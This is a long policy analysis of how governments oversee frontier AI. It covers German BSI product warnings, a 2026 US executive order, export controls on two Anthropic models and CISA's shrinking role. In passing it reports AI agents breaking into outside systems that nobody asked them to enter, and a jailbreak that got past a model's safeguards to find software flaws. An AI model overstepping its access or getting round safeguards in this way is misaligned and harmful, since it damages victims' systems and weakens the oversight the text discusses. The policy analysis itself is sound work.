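Suppose the BSI wanted to name a new AI agent in a warning because nobody yet knows the limits of what it can do. The first condition would be easy to meet if the agent runs inside customers' systems. Like antivirus software, it has broad permissions, and its maker can change it remotely more often than anyone could inspect it. Outsiders can also influence it through prompt injection. By the Münster court's reasoning, almost any agent with access to a company's files has a security gap.

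It is harder to say whether the old definition covers a model that is secure itself but good at breaking into other systems. The definition refers to a property through which outsiders can enter "other people's" systems, and read literally, this could include hacking skill. That reading would also cover security testers' ordinary tools, so a court might well reject it.

The second condition is the main obstacle to a warning based only on a lack of knowledge. The BSI did not know whether Russia would misuse Kaspersky's software, but it could cite the software's access, the war and earlier Russian cyberattacks. The absence of testing does not by itself indicate danger. The agency would have evidence to cite if an earlier version of the model had left its test environment, or if a closely related model had attacked real companies. After the summer of 2026, it could have made such an argument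 about several models.

The warning might still fail the proportionality test. The BSI could tell Kaspersky's customers to switch because almost all the well-known alternatives worked reliably and did not depend on Moscow. If every frontier model has unknown limits, customers who switch from one to another pay for the change without becoming safer.

Future warnings fall under section 13 of the new BSI Act. In the bill that the Bundestag printed, the agency may warn about weaknesses "and other security risks", but the paragraph on naming a manufacturer mentions only weaknesses and malicious programs. The same paragraph also lets the agency name a product when it recommends security measures. A recommendation to run an AI agent only on an isolated machine would therefore be easier to defend than a warning not to buy it. Kaspersky lobbied to limit warnings further, to flaws that a patch can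 fix, according to *Konkretisierung der Rolle des BSI sowie der Warnbefugnis des BSI* (2024), an entry in the Lobbyregister, Germany's register of lobbyists. Such a rule would exclude nearly everything that worries agencies about frontier models.

### Whether to name before the facts are in

Supporters of early naming can argue that uncertainty is a bigger problem for customers than for the developer, which can order more tests. If an agency waits for certainty, customers, who have less information, have to rely on the developer's marketing when they make decisions.

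Wrongly naming a company does it serious damage, but the loss to society is smaller than the company's lost revenue. Most of Kaspersky's former customers presumably bought antivirus software from someone else, so the net loss is the expense of switching and the loss of a competitor. The objection about fairness remains, because an innocent company may have lost most of its market without a trial, and its rivals' gains do not compensate it.

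For AI, the strongest reason for caution is that developers would have an incentive to give AISI and CAISI less access if a poor test result led straight to a public warning. Developers that had never cooperated would then escape attention. States also find it easier to name foreign products than those of their own leading companies, so even a well-founded warning can look like trade policy.

An agency can avoid some of this by stating what information a developer has not provided. For example, it could say, "The developer has given no government body the results of any hacking tests on this version." Anyone with evidence can dispute that statement, and the developer can resolve the problem by sharing the results. The BSI already has a limited power of this kind, since it can publicly name a manufacturer that refuses its requests for information. This approach puts public pressure only on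 developers that don't cooperate.

### Notice, confidence, expiry and correction

Between silence and an open-ended warning, agencies can borrow safeguards from the laws above. The table compares three of them.

| | BSI Act, section 13 (bill) | US directive of 2017 | Section 6(b) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notice to the maker | In good time, unless it would defeat the purpose | Chance to respond after the announcement, before removals began | Normally at least 15 days before |
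| Basis | Sufficient indications of danger | Known or reasonably suspected threat, vulnerability or risk | Reasonable steps to ensure accuracy and fairness |
| Expiry | Six months, unless the indications persist | None | None |
| Correction | Public, without delay | No set procedure | Retraction in an equivalent manner |

The easiest precaution is to notify the developer before publishing the warning. The developer may know that a test used an outdated version or the wrong settings, and a few days are often enough to find out. The agency can publish sooner if attacks have begun. It should not let the developer block the warning, but it can publish the developer's reply alongside it.

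None of the three laws requires the agency to state how confident it is. The warning of 15 March 2022 rated the risk at level 4, or high, on a numbered scale (BSI, 2022), but the rating did not show how likely the BSI thought an attack through Kaspersky's software was. An agency could state separately how bad the harm would be, how likely it is and how good the evidence is. In a warning about an AI agent, it might report that the product followed planted instructions in 12 of 40 tests and that nobody has tested it with access to a payment system.

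An expiry date on a warning requires the agency to review it. Germany's Constitutional Court ruled in 2018 that authorities could not leave reports of food-hygiene violations online indefinitely, because the harm to the business grows while the information loses value. AI models change faster than food businesses do, so a warning about one version may be out of date within weeks. But an expiry rule achieves little if renewal is easy, as shown by the Kaspersky warning, which has been in force for more than four and a half years. The rule could also require an agency that renews a warning to publish what it has learned since the last one.

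A correction works only if it reaches the people who read the warning. In December 2025 the Cologne court refused to block the BSI from publishing a report that called a company's security concept "conspicuous". According to heise online's *BSI may criticize security concept as "conspicuous"*, the judges did not consider the damage irreparable because the company could respond with press releases or updated evaluations. That reasoning is more plausible for one finding in a long report than for a warning like the one against Kaspersky. A press release will not bring back many of a developer's customers once they have moved their data and retrained their staff.

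## Where agency statements stand in US federal policy

In Germany, a developer that wants to dispute a product warning knows whom to argue with, because the BSI both examines products and warns about them. In the United States, at least seven offices speak for the federal government on AI risk. This is how they stood in early December 2026:

| Office | Its part in AI risk | What force it has |
|---|---|---|
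| President and White House | Executive orders, and an accord with AI companies | Orders bind federal agencies, but the accord is voluntary |
| AI task force under Jay Clayton | Coordinates the government's dealings with AI companies and critical infrastructure | Advice to the President, and deadlines that companies have accepted |
| Commerce Department | Export licences | Can interrupt the supply of a model |
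| CAISSI, Commerce's testing centre | Tests models by agreement with their developers | Voluntary |
| NSA | Decides which models are powerful enough for early review, and protects classified systems | The review is voluntary, but its directives on classified systems are binding |
| Treasury | Forms a clearinghouse for software flaws | Voluntary for companies |
| CISA | Gives directives to civilian agencies and advice to everyone else | Binding only inside government |

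Much of this arrangement took shape after Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Jerome Powell, the outgoing chair of the Federal Reserve, soon called Wall Street's chief executives to an urgent meeting about the model, according to the Associated Press' *Trump signs an executive order to vet top AI models* (2026). The White House's Office of the National Cyber Director led calls with technology companies. CISA's acting director, Nick Andersen, joined some of them but had little influence on the process, according to a source cited in Axios' *Trump hobbled top cyber agency just as AI learned to hack*.

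### The order Trump postponed and then signed

President Trump was due to sign an executive order on AI and cybersecurity on 21 May 2026, but the White House cancelled the ceremony about three hours beforehand. Trump told reporters that the order might "get in the way" of the American lead over China. *AI Governance by Phone Call* (Frazier and Rozenshtein, 2026) reports that David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, had called that morning. Sacks reportedly passed on the industry's worry that a voluntary review of new models would become a licensing system. But days earlier, Steve Bannon and more than 60 allies had urged Trump to make testing mandatory.

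Trump signed the order on 2 June. The text, in the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), mostly gives work to the government itself:

- CISA had 30 days to issue directives that speed up the defence of civilian agencies, and to help local authorities, rural hospitals and small banks get security tools.
- Treasury had 30 days to form a clearinghouse that coordinates the search for software flaws, confirms that they are real and decides which patches come first.
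- Treasury, the NSA and CISA had 60 days to develop a classified test of models' hacking ability and a voluntary framework for reviewing models before release.
- The Attorney General was to give priority to prosecuting people who use AI to break into computers.

CISA's directive on patching priorities, BOD 26-04, came out the same month.

The clearinghouse could merge duplicate reports of software flaws and decide how urgent they are. If three companies point their models at the same web server software, for example, its maintainers may receive three reports of the same flaw. CISA already does similar work, so Treasury was a surprising choice. Frazier and Rozenshtein suggest that Bessent's large role in AI policy since Mythos may explain it.

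CISA's part in the clearinghouse is smaller than early reports implied. In May, Axios reported from a summary of the draft order that CISA would have a "coordinating role" on vulnerabilities. But Gizmodo's *Here's the Executive Order on AI That Gave Trump Cold Feet* printed the full draft, which directed Treasury to form the clearinghouse "in consultation with" the national cyber director, the NSA and CISA. The signed order uses the same words. Neither text put CISA in charge of coordination, so it lost nothing between the draft and the signing. Axios still considered the plan a step down from CISA's central role in finding and warning about exploitable flaws. The order leaves agencies' legal powers unchanged, so CISA keeps its directives and its catalogue of exploited flaws.

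CISA has a stronger position, at least on paper, in the part about frontier models, where it shares the lead with Treasury and the NSA. NIST, whose centre tests models, is only consulted through the Commerce Department. The NSA's director decides which models count as "covered frontier models" but must consult CISA's director.

The important change from the draft was to cut the maximum review period from 90 days to 30. Developers may give the government access to a covered model for up to that long before they release it to "other trusted partners". *Oversight by Invitation* (Loring, Lee and colleagues, 2026), a law firm's analysis, points out that no one has defined those partners and that the developer largely controls whether and when the period starts. It might never start for a model its developer never meant to release, such as the OpenAI model behind most of the Hugging Face intrusion.

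Loring and colleagues also argue that the framework provides observation rather than oversight because it doesn't include the power to say no. Under the order's own terms, its section on frontier models cannot be read to authorise mandatory licensing. The administration's reason, given in the order's first paragraph, is that the United States leads in AI because it refuses to "stifle this innovation with overly burdensome regulation". Frazier and Rozenshtein, who supported the order, accept that a company that takes part ships later than one that doesn't, and they doubt that the testing centre has enough staff to review every model in time.

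### Fable 5 and Mythos 5 go dark

Ten days later, on 12 June, the government ordered Anthropic to suspend all access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 by foreign nationals, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. Fable 5 had been on sale for three days. Anthropic switched both models off for everyone. The suspension order did not breach the executive order's promise about licensing, because that promise covers only one section of the executive order and Commerce was using its separate power over exports.

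The government was worried about a jailbreak, a way of phrasing requests that gets past a model's safeguards. Amazon researchers had used one to make Fable 5 identify software flaws and, in one case, produce code showing how to exploit one. The two sides disagree about how serious this was and how Anthropic reacted.

Officials told Fox Business that the method gave access to the full hacking abilities of Anthropic's more advanced model (*Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*). They also said the company had dismissed their concerns, although it knew this release would be the first test of the new executive order. A source close to Anthropic replied that the first call included no details, only a request to withdraw Fable 5 within 90 minutes.

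Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says that the government's letter did not specify the security concern. The company called the jailbreak narrow and warned that applying the same standard to every developer would stop nearly all new releases. It still wants the government to be able to block unsafe releases under a law with a clear and fair procedure.

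According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), several weaker models found the same flaws, and every model the company tried, including its own small Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration code. If that is right, the ban kept very little from attackers. Anthropic had an obvious interest in the result, but other laboratories could repeat the test if they had the report. The company also reports that researchers at the Commerce Department's testing centre judged both its old and new safeguards to be extraordinarily strong.

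The government removed its controls in two steps. On 26 June, it allowed more than 100 American companies and federal agencies to use Mythos 5 again. In a letter quoted by Fortune (2026), Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick cited "significant progress" in dealing with the risks. On 30 June, the government lifted the controls on both models, and Fable 5 returned the next day with a new filter that blocks the reported method in over 99% of cases. The filter also blocks more harmless programming requests than the old one.

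Anthropic promised the government earlier access to its models, staff to work with official testers, and computing power for their research. It also agreed to take part in Treasury's clearinghouse. It said it had dealt with the national cyber director, the White House science office, Treasury, Commerce and "relevant national security agencies" over the previous ten weeks, but did not name CISA.

Other developers noticed the export controls on Anthropic's models. Nextgov's *US to lift export controls on key Anthropic models* (2026) reports that OpenAI limited the first release of three GPT-5.6 models after talking to officials, but said it did not want such reviews to become the long-term default. The executive order's framework is voluntary, but since June every developer has known that refusing a request may lead to export controls. According to Bove's *Anthropic’s AI models are back online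 after a two-week government standoff* (2026), Politico reported that the administration had asked Anthropic to withdraw Fable voluntarily. The controls came after the company resisted.

Some people worry that the government might use such pressure selectively. The Pentagon was already in court with Anthropic, which it had labelled a "supply-chain risk" after the company refused to allow some military uses of its models. No public evidence shows that this dispute caused the export order, and Amazon's report gave officials a separate reason for it. But because the procedure has no published criteria, officials would find it hard to prove that they would have treated another company the same way.

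### Two messages in one June week

On 22 June, with both models still offline, the Five Eyes agencies issued their call to prepare for frontier AI within months. David Imbordino, the head of the NSA's cybersecurity directorate, and Andersen of CISA signed for the United States, according to CyberScoop. Four days later Commerce partly reopened access to Mythos 5. That week, one part of the government was telling companies that a model was too dangerous to share, while the NSA and CISA were telling them to prepare for such models.

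Two official statements are coherent if both can be true and a reader can act on both. A reader may be unable to act on both even when both can be true.

The June messages are compatible, since a model can be dangerous in the wrong hands today even if similar models spread within the year. The restriction and the warning could even support each other, if the restriction gave defenders more time and the warning explained how to use it.

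The export order partly conflicted with the agencies' advice that organisations use AI in their own defence, because it had just removed two of the best tools for doing so. The NSA, whose own official signed the statement, lost access to the latest version of Mythos, which it had been using. Defenders in Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, whose agencies had also signed, had to wait longer than the American organisations that regained Mythos 5 on 26 June. But defenders could still use other models, and most of the statement's advice, such as disconnecting old servers, doesn't require AI.

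The restriction's value also depends on how long it can keep a capability from spreading. In CyberScoop's *Why blocking AI models won’t stop the cyber threats they create* (2026), Jessica Ji and Andrew Lohn of Georgetown University call such controls a temporary solution at best, because rival laboratories soon catch up and some publish their models' weights. They want the government to put the effort into defence instead. A delay of a few months could still help a water company a lot if it is halfway through replacing its control systems. But the government would have to explain the purpose of the delay to the company, and that explanation was missing even from the letter to Anthropic.

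Commerce and the cybersecurity agencies could have avoided much of the confusion by including a paragraph in the June statement explaining why two models were unavailable, whether the concern applied to similar ones, and which tools defenders should use in the meantime.

### A private rulebook and a public accord

The framework that the executive order had asked for followed in early August. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and others met officials at the White House on 4 August and came away with a voluntary process for frontier models, but the government kept the text private. Smaller developers were unhappy, reports Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private*. In September a group of advocates asked Trump to publish it, in ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026). (ARI is Americans for Responsible Innovation, a non-profit that campaigns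 for AI safeguards.)

The NSA has good reason to keep its test questions secret, since a developer could train a model to pass them, but that reason doesn't apply to the rules about who submits a model, when and to whom. Keeping those rules secret also makes public warnings harder to interpret. If a new model appears and no agency comments, a hospital can't tell whether the government tested the model and was satisfied, tested it and classified the result, or never saw it. Rozen, Acharya and Shakil (2026) reported in June that even published details of the Commerce Department's testing agreements with Google, xAI and Microsoft had disappeared from its website.

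A more visible agreement followed on 29 September, when Trump and AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *What's In A Name?* (2026), by the law firm Arnold & Porter, describes the accord's voluntary commitments. On 4 October the President announced the Super Intelligence Force, a task force under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. Its job is to "coordinate the federal government’s engagement" with infrastructure operators, AI companies and civil society, according to *White House AI task force faces expertise, partnership challenges* (Geller, 2026).

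The task force's charter, adopted on 15 October, gives it 120 days, or until about 12 February 2027. *White House's AI task force gets to work* (Gold, 2026) reports that the task force commissioned a report from the President's science advisers on cybersecurity and critical infrastructure, biosecurity, and the control of AI models. On 12 November it discussed how to get critical industries to report AI-powered attacks. *Trump AI task force targets AI-powered cyberattack reporting* (Constantin, 2026) describes two ideas from that meeting: national standards for developers to report safety incidents, and a way for banks, energy companies and emergency services to disclose attacks without fear of legal consequences. The vice-chair, Emil Michael of the Defense Department, reported progress on the national standards. The law that protects companies when they share information about attacks expires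 on 11 December.

On 3 December the White House set deadlines for the accord. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December, according to Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026). Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due by 31 January 2027, so the auditors may start work a month before there is a common standard to audit against. The agreement goes further than the October guidance from NIST, the NSA and CISA, which only recommended outside auditors and gave no date. A company that misses a deadline breaks no law, but the administration has already taken one developer's models off the market.

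### CISA, "at the table, not in the game"

An industry source used that phrase in speaking to Axios in May, and much of what followed fits it. CISA has lost about a third of its staff since the start of 2025. Its chief AI officer left that year and had not been replaced by May 2026. When Anthropic gave several federal agencies early access to Mythos Preview, CISA was not among the first. The executive order then told CISA to help rural hospitals and small utilities get access to such models where appropriate, which would be easier if CISA had used one itself.

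The administration's budget for the coming year proposed to cut up to $707 million and as many as 766 more jobs from the agency. In late June, however, Homeland Security Secretary Markwayne Mullin promised to refill about 600 posts, saying it was "about half-staffed from what we need to be". By 9 September, around 250 recruits were waiting for security clearances, according to Smalley (2026), in *CISA head says agency must change quickly*.

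Part of the reason for CISA's decline is personal. A source familiar with Trump's thinking told Axios that the President associates the agency with Chris Krebs, its former director, who vouched for the security of the 2020 election, which Trump lost. Other arguments for a smaller role are more substantive. Even before the cuts, some experts doubted how well CISA protected critical infrastructure. The NSA has more experience breaking into systems, which helps it judge whether a model can do so, and the test it leads is classified. James Lewis, a former American cyber diplomat, thought a secondary role focused on cybersecurity was probably the best CISA could expect.

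Critics answer that test results must also reach thousands of water companies and hospitals, and that CISA has spent years building those contacts. Experts told Geller (2026), in *As the White House touts its AI task force*, that without CISA the task force could struggle to work with infrastructure operators. The cuts have already done some damage to these relationships. Axios' industry source reported that companies no longer knew whom to share threat intelligence with. In May, Tech Policy Press described an emerging evaluation system led by the intelligence services, with the civilian regulator sidelined. The later choice of an intelligence chief and a defence official to lead the task force is consistent with that description.

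CISA may still attend the task force's meetings, although public accounts of the task force don't mention it. It also kept working with the other agencies, publishing the guidance on escaped agents with NIST and the NSA the day after the task force adopted its charter. In late November the White House's *President Trump Unleashes Whole-of-Government Effort to Protect America’s Critical Infrastructure* (2026) presented the administration's work as a coordinated effort across government. But outsiders can't easily see coordination when the agency that infrastructure operators know best isn't mentioned.

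Some people want CISA to have a larger role again. A report in August urged the government to designate AI as a critical infrastructure sector with CISA as its lead agency (Johnson, 2026, *The push to designate AI as the next critical infrastructure sector*). The designation would give AI companies more federal help against intruders, but it would do less for the people at risk from the companies' own models.

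The next CISA director may not seek a larger role for the agency. The nominee, Michael LoSapio, is the chief information security officer of the software company Palantir, and he appeared before the Senate Homeland Security Committee on 19 November. *Trump’s CISA director pick ducks questions about budget, staffing, priorities* (Geller, 2026) reports that he gave only general answers when asked how to restore the agency. He did say that CISA's sole purpose is to give defenders resources and information. On that view, CISA would advise people on how to deal with powerful AI models and leave the models themselves to others.

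### When the President disagrees

On 9 September, Andersen warned that Americans "know the worst that can happen" if the country doesn't quickly fix its weak systems, and told reporters that AI had changed the threat. Five days later, Trump called fears that AI would destroy humanity a "hoax" (Associated Press, *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax'*, 2026). By early November he was saying "I don't mind guardrails", provided they did not leave the United States far behind China (Reuters, *Trump says AI risks can be managed*, 2026). On 19 November he told foreign leaders that AI had "bad elements" that needed careful management, but that "we oppose any form of robust regulation" (Bloomberg, *Trump warns against robust regulations*, 2026).

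Trump's and Andersen's statements can both be true because they concern different risks. Trump was dismissing human extinction, and Andersen was talking about hackers breaking into old computer systems. A busy executive might not notice the difference, however, since a headline about an AI "hoax" does not specify which risk is meant.

How much the President's words weaken a CISA statement depends on what the reader needs it for. An advisory that identifies a flaw and a patch remains almost as useful, and a binding directive keeps its legal force until someone changes it. A general warning about future models is much easier to undermine because it relies mainly on the authority of the people who sign it.

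Companies also read official statements for hints about future rules. If CISA recommends that developers report escaped agents, a developer may want to know whether reporting will soon be required. CISA can't answer that, because it has no power to make the rule and little visible influence on those who do. In autumn 2026, the accord and the task force's deadlines were better guides to future rules, although the President opposed "robust" regulation. A developer might reasonably have followed CISA's technical advice but ignored the agency when planning for regulation.

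### What Congress might change

Democrats take over important committees in January 2027 after the midterm elections. At a House Oversight Committee hearing on 2 December, they promised investigations of AI companies and new rules in response to the year's break-ins by AI agents (Johnson, 2026, *House Dems foreshadow an aggressive tone on AI, regulation*).

The most developed plan at the hearing was the SAFE AI Act. Two Democrats, Don Beyer and Sara Jacobs, and a Republican, Celeste Maloy, published an outline of it in November. It would require AI companies to publish and follow safety frameworks for their models, disclose how they use AI to do research and development autonomously, and set up channels for working with the government and outside researchers on safety. Companies that broke the rules would face civil penalties. Morgan Plummer of Americans for Responsible Innovation also called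 for compulsory tests of hacking ability before release, and reports of serious incidents to federal regulators. A separate bill would create a federal body to investigate AI-driven hacks. In the Senate, Maria Cantwell, a Democrat, and Mike Rounds, a Republican, have written a joint letter on the subject.

Republicans on the committee doubted that new law was needed. Eric Burlison first wanted to know where "existing laws are inadequate", and feared that a rule that took two or three years to write would be out of date by the time it was finished. Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, a non-profit that favours light regulation, argued that the break-ins resulted from decisions by the people who built the test environments, handed out the credentials and supervised the runs, and that the law can therefore require those people to take reasonable care. Chilson also thought the Federal Trade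 Commission could pursue AI companies for deceptive practices.

This argument works better for some laws than for others. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal law against hacking, requires intent to access a computer without authorisation. In many of the 2026 cases nobody had asked the agent to break in, so a prosecutor would struggle to prove intent. Senator Josh Hawley, a Republican, has suggested amending the act to make developers criminally liable for what their agents do. A negligence claim does not require intent, and a victim like Hugging Face could try one today. But the victim has to know that it was attacked and by whom, and existing law gives a developer little reason to disclose this.

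Any bill would also need Trump's signature or a two-thirds majority in both chambers. Unless one becomes law, the accord's commitments will depend on the companies' consent and the administration's interest.

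## How much oversight power cybersecurity agencies should have

Congress could give the government much more power over AI developers without giving any to CISA, whose main job is to defend networks. Most people who want closer oversight would give the new powers to another body, such as a testing centre, an investigation board or a new regulator. The government therefore has to decide separately how much power it needs and how much of that power CISA should have.

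### Adviser, tester, investigator, gatekeeper

An agency could have any of four roles, each of which adds a power to the one before:

- An adviser collects what others choose to share, and publishes warnings and guidance.
- A tester can also examine a model before its release.
- An investigator can also find out what happened after an incident, if necessary by ordering people to answer questions and hand over documents.
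- A gatekeeper can also delay a release.

Towards AI developers, CISA and the NCSC are advisers. The US Commerce Department's testing centre and Britain's AISI are testers, but only by agreement.

*After Mythos*, a memo by Rosen and Covino for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), proposes strengthening advice and testing while keeping both voluntary. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence would gather information on AI risks and pass it to CISA and other defenders. The Commerce Department's centre would keep testing models, with a basis in statute and at least $84 million a year. It would also negotiate access to models that developers use only internally, because existing agreements appear to cover only models intended for release. Such access might have given officials an early look at the research model behind most of the Hugging Face intrusion.

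*Making AI Work for Cyber Defenders*, a report from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), another think tank, calls for compulsory government testing of every new model trained with more than a set amount of computing power. Testers would have 30 days to look for sharp jumps in about 10 to 15 dangerous skills, including hacking, and in a similar number of worrying behaviours, such as evading oversight. The government would need to clear "a high bar" to hold a model for longer, so the tester would have limited power to delay releases. Google's charitable arm paid for the report, and Google's models would face the review. In October, Senators Maria Cantwell and Mike Rounds also asked for compulsory standards and independent testing, according to Johnson's (2026) *Senators press Trump admin to rally federal government around AI safety, security*.

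Senator Ed Markey, a Democrat, has proposed a Cybersecurity and AI Board of Investigations. The president would appoint its five members and the Senate would confirm them for five-year terms, with no more than three from one party. *New bill would create federal investigative body for AI-driven hacks* (Johnson, 2026) reports that the board could subpoena witnesses when AI agents break into federal systems or critical infrastructure. It could also study near misses, but it would not assign legal fault.

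The clearest proposal for a gatekeeper is the "release gate regulation" described in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024). Regulators would decide whether to authorise a high-risk model after independent tests, and could first ask for more tests, stronger safeguards or further training. Belfield had AI safety institutes and regulators in mind for this role, not a cybersecurity agency.

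A bill called the AI Kill Switch Act would instead require a way to shut down AI agents. O'Grady (2026), in *The AI Kill Switch Act is repeating the Clipper Chip’s mistakes*, objects that this would build a back door into the agents. The Clipper Chip was a US encryption chip of the 1990s to which the government would have held spare keys. An attacker who gained control of a kill switch could turn off agents defending a power grid. Authority to delay a launch avoids this danger because it needs no mechanism inside the model.

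Proposals for early-warning systems start with advice but can grow into something stronger. Mehta would begin with voluntary reports to Commerce's export control bureau, with the testing centre as technical judge, and expects legislation to follow. A formula would help decide how many safeguards each internal model needs:

*risk score* = *C* × *A* × *R*

where *C* is the computing power used in training, *A* is the model's autonomy and *R* is its reach into other systems. *A* and *R* run from 0 to 1. A model with half the maximum autonomy and a tenth of the maximum reach would score 5% of what the same computing power could score. A high score, or a lack of independent testing, would bring more audits and slower deployment. The weakness is that a model in a sealed laboratory scores close to zero until it gets out, as OpenAI's did. Mehta therefore sets a minimum value of *R* for very capable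 models, but somebody still has to choose that minimum.

A US agency that controlled access to AI systems would also decide what hospitals in Leeds or Melbourne can use. After the United States cut off access to two Anthropic models in June 2026, Woodward and Rogoyski called for published criteria, advance consultation and exemptions for allies. They want developers to keep serving allied cybersecurity agencies, infrastructure operators and incident responders even when everyone else loses access.

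### The argument for a larger role

The case for giving cybersecurity agencies more power rests on four premises:

1. Developers cannot put an upper limit on the cyber risk of what they build.
2. Much of the loss falls on people outside the company.
3. The agencies hold information about attackers that others lack.
4. No other body can act on that information as fast.

CSIS argues that developers can't limit the risk because there is no agreed method for predicting which skills will improve sharply in the next model. A model's overall ability rises fairly predictably with computing power, data and size, but some skills improve more than others.

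A 30-day agency review can be useful even if the developer has tested the model for months without finding the limit of its abilities. The agency doesn't have to be better than the developer, as long as it makes different mistakes. Suppose the developer's tests miss a dangerous skill 20% of the time and the agency's tests miss it 30% of the time. If the errors are independent, both miss it only 6% of the time. The real figure would be higher, because the two teams use similar methods and may miss the same things.

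Woodward and Rogoyski argue that OpenAI's models followed their instructions to find complex paths through a computer system, and that people had failed to enforce any boundary. If they are right, much of the near-term risk comes from poor containment, which a developer can limit with ordinary engineering. Although this weakens the premise, the case for a cybersecurity agency still holds, because its staff know more about sealing a network than about training a model. The argument suggests that the agency should inspect the laboratory as well as the model.

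Losses to outsiders are easier to show. In June 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into a statistics portal of Services Australia, the country's social services agency. OpenAI learned of the break-in in August. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said the company did not tell the government until 10 September, when it emailed its findings to a general inbox, Johnson reports.

A company might take too much risk even if it behaves rationally. Suppose launching immediately is worth $100 million to a developer and its customers, but carries a 5% chance of a $4 billion loss to others. The expected loss is $200 million. If the developer expects to pay only a tenth of any damage, its own expected cost is $20 million, so it launches, even though waiting would leave society $100 million better off overall.

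Opponents of new regulation can answer that developers would have the right incentive without any agency if courts made them pay for all the damage their models cause. Such liability would help, but a hospital would first have to learn which model the intruder used and who made it, and the developer would argue that the intruder is responsible. Compensation also comes too late for a patient who died because an ambulance had to go to another hospital.

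Agencies still have special knowledge, but it is narrower than it used to be. Intelligence services can read the plans of hostile states, which no company can lawfully do. But developers see what customers ask their models to do, and Google reported the ARTEX attacks weeks before the NCSC reported similar ones. What the agencies know also seems like a reason for them to share more, which they can do as advisers.

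Some threat information is hard to share with companies. A company may lack staff with security clearances, and an agency may not be able to reveal a threat without exposing its source. An agency that receives reports from several developers can also spot patterns that no single developer could see. In Mehta's scheme, an alarm would go off if the same jailbreak worked on models from two companies within one reporting period. Detecting such patterns requires a trusted place to send reports, but not the power to stop a launch.

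In the United States, the weakest part of the case for giving cybersecurity agencies oversight power is the assumption that they would act quickly. CISA still has no permanent director, and Rosenzweig (2026) noted in *Quo iisti CSRB?* on 20 November that the White House had no national cyber director either. In June, the Commerce Department, not a cybersecurity agency, interrupted the supply of two models with a letter, and Anthropic switched them off. A developer can always switch off its models faster than any agency can.

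A developer can't tell thousands of hospitals which servers to disconnect, and most hospitals would not know whether to believe an email from a developer. A cybersecurity agency already has the contacts and people on duty to answer the phone, so it is better placed to warn defenders, though not to stop a model.

There is therefore good reason for some public body to check developers' work, since models are unpredictable and outsiders bear losses. There is also good reason to involve cybersecurity agencies, mostly in interpreting test results and warning people, because they have relevant intelligence and contacts. The case for letting them delay a release also requires that outsiders be safer after the wait, which depends on whether defenders use the time and whether attackers can get a similar model elsewhere.

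The second condition is already in doubt. Woodward and Rogoyski describe a joint British and American test of Kimi K3, an open-weight model that the Chinese company Moonshot AI announced in July 2026. It got all the way through a simulated company network once in ten attempts, while the strongest closed models succeeded six or seven times in ten. A delay could have kept the better tool from attackers for some months, but they would still have had a weaker one.

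### The Cyber Safety Review Board

The United States has already tried using a board to investigate cyber incidents. President Biden created the Cyber Safety Review Board by executive order in 2021, modeled loosely on the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates plane crashes. The review board, whose members came from government and industry, completed three reviews. They covered a flaw in the widely used Log4j software, the Lapsus$ hacking group and a Chinese intrusion into Microsoft's email service.

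The Microsoft review, published in spring 2024, is the best evidence that such a board can change what a company does. The board found that Microsoft could have prevented the intrusion and criticised its security culture. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, then told all staff to put security ahead of other priorities. *What's Next for the Cyber Safety Review Board?* (Greene, 2025) credits the board with this change. This is an insider's judgement, since Greene helped create the board and later sat on it. The embarrassment of the intrusion might have led Microsoft to act even without the review.

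The board had no subpoena power. Only the President, the Secretary of Homeland Security or CISA's director could assign it an incident, according to Hanson (2026), in *Major Outages Mount as Trump-Emptied Cyber Board Sits Vacant*. In January 2025 it was examining how Chinese hackers known as Salt Typhoon had got into at least nine telecommunications companies. On 20 January, the day President Trump took office, the Department of Homeland Security dismissed the members of all its advisory committees, including the board's. The acting secretary wrote in a memo of "eliminating the misuse of resources", according to The Record's *Trump administration dismisses members of all DHS advisory panels, including CSRB*.

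The dismissals covered every committee, so they are weak evidence that anyone wanted to stop this particular inquiry. They still stopped it, which is the main complaint in Brookings' *Why dismantling the PCLOB and CSRB threatens privacy and national security*. In May 2025, a group of Democratic senators asked the department to re-establish the board (Sen. Warner's office, 2025). Representative Andrew Garbarino, a Republican, wanted a review of its structure first because he saw no mechanism to prevent conflicts of interest. His concern was reasonable, since members from technology companies sometimes had to judge customers or competitors. Greene acknowledges that they often had to withdraw from cases.

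The board still had no members in November 2026, when Microsoft's email, American air traffic control, JPMorgan Chase and the NSA's classified network all had outages within six days. Officials linked none of them to hackers. Microsoft, the aviation authority and the NSA each explained its own outage, but Hanson found no federal account that examined the outages together.

### What companies tell a body that can hurt them

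Greene now thinks the board's closeness to CISA was perhaps the biggest mistake in its design. The board made its recommendations to the Secretary through CISA's director, so most companies saw it as part of CISA. Some victims of Salt Typhoon feared that CISA, which was helping them, would pass what they said to the board. Greene spent much of late 2024 assuring them that it would not. Companies were more comfortable sharing embarrassing details with the FBI, a law enforcement agency, and the NSA, a spy agency, than with CISA, whose only job is to defend them.

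This is one official's account, and nobody has measured how much information CISA lost. But the board could only criticise companies in public, not fine them or compel testimony. If companies withheld information from CISA because of the board, they would probably tell a gatekeeper even less.

US aviation splits regulation and accident investigation between two agencies. The Federal Aviation Administration writes and enforces the rules. The National Transportation Safety Board finds the probable cause of an accident and makes recommendations, but it cannot punish anyone, and lawyers cannot use its reports as evidence in suits for damages. Congress made the board fully independent of the Transportation Department in 1974, partly because its investigators sometimes have to criticise the regulator.

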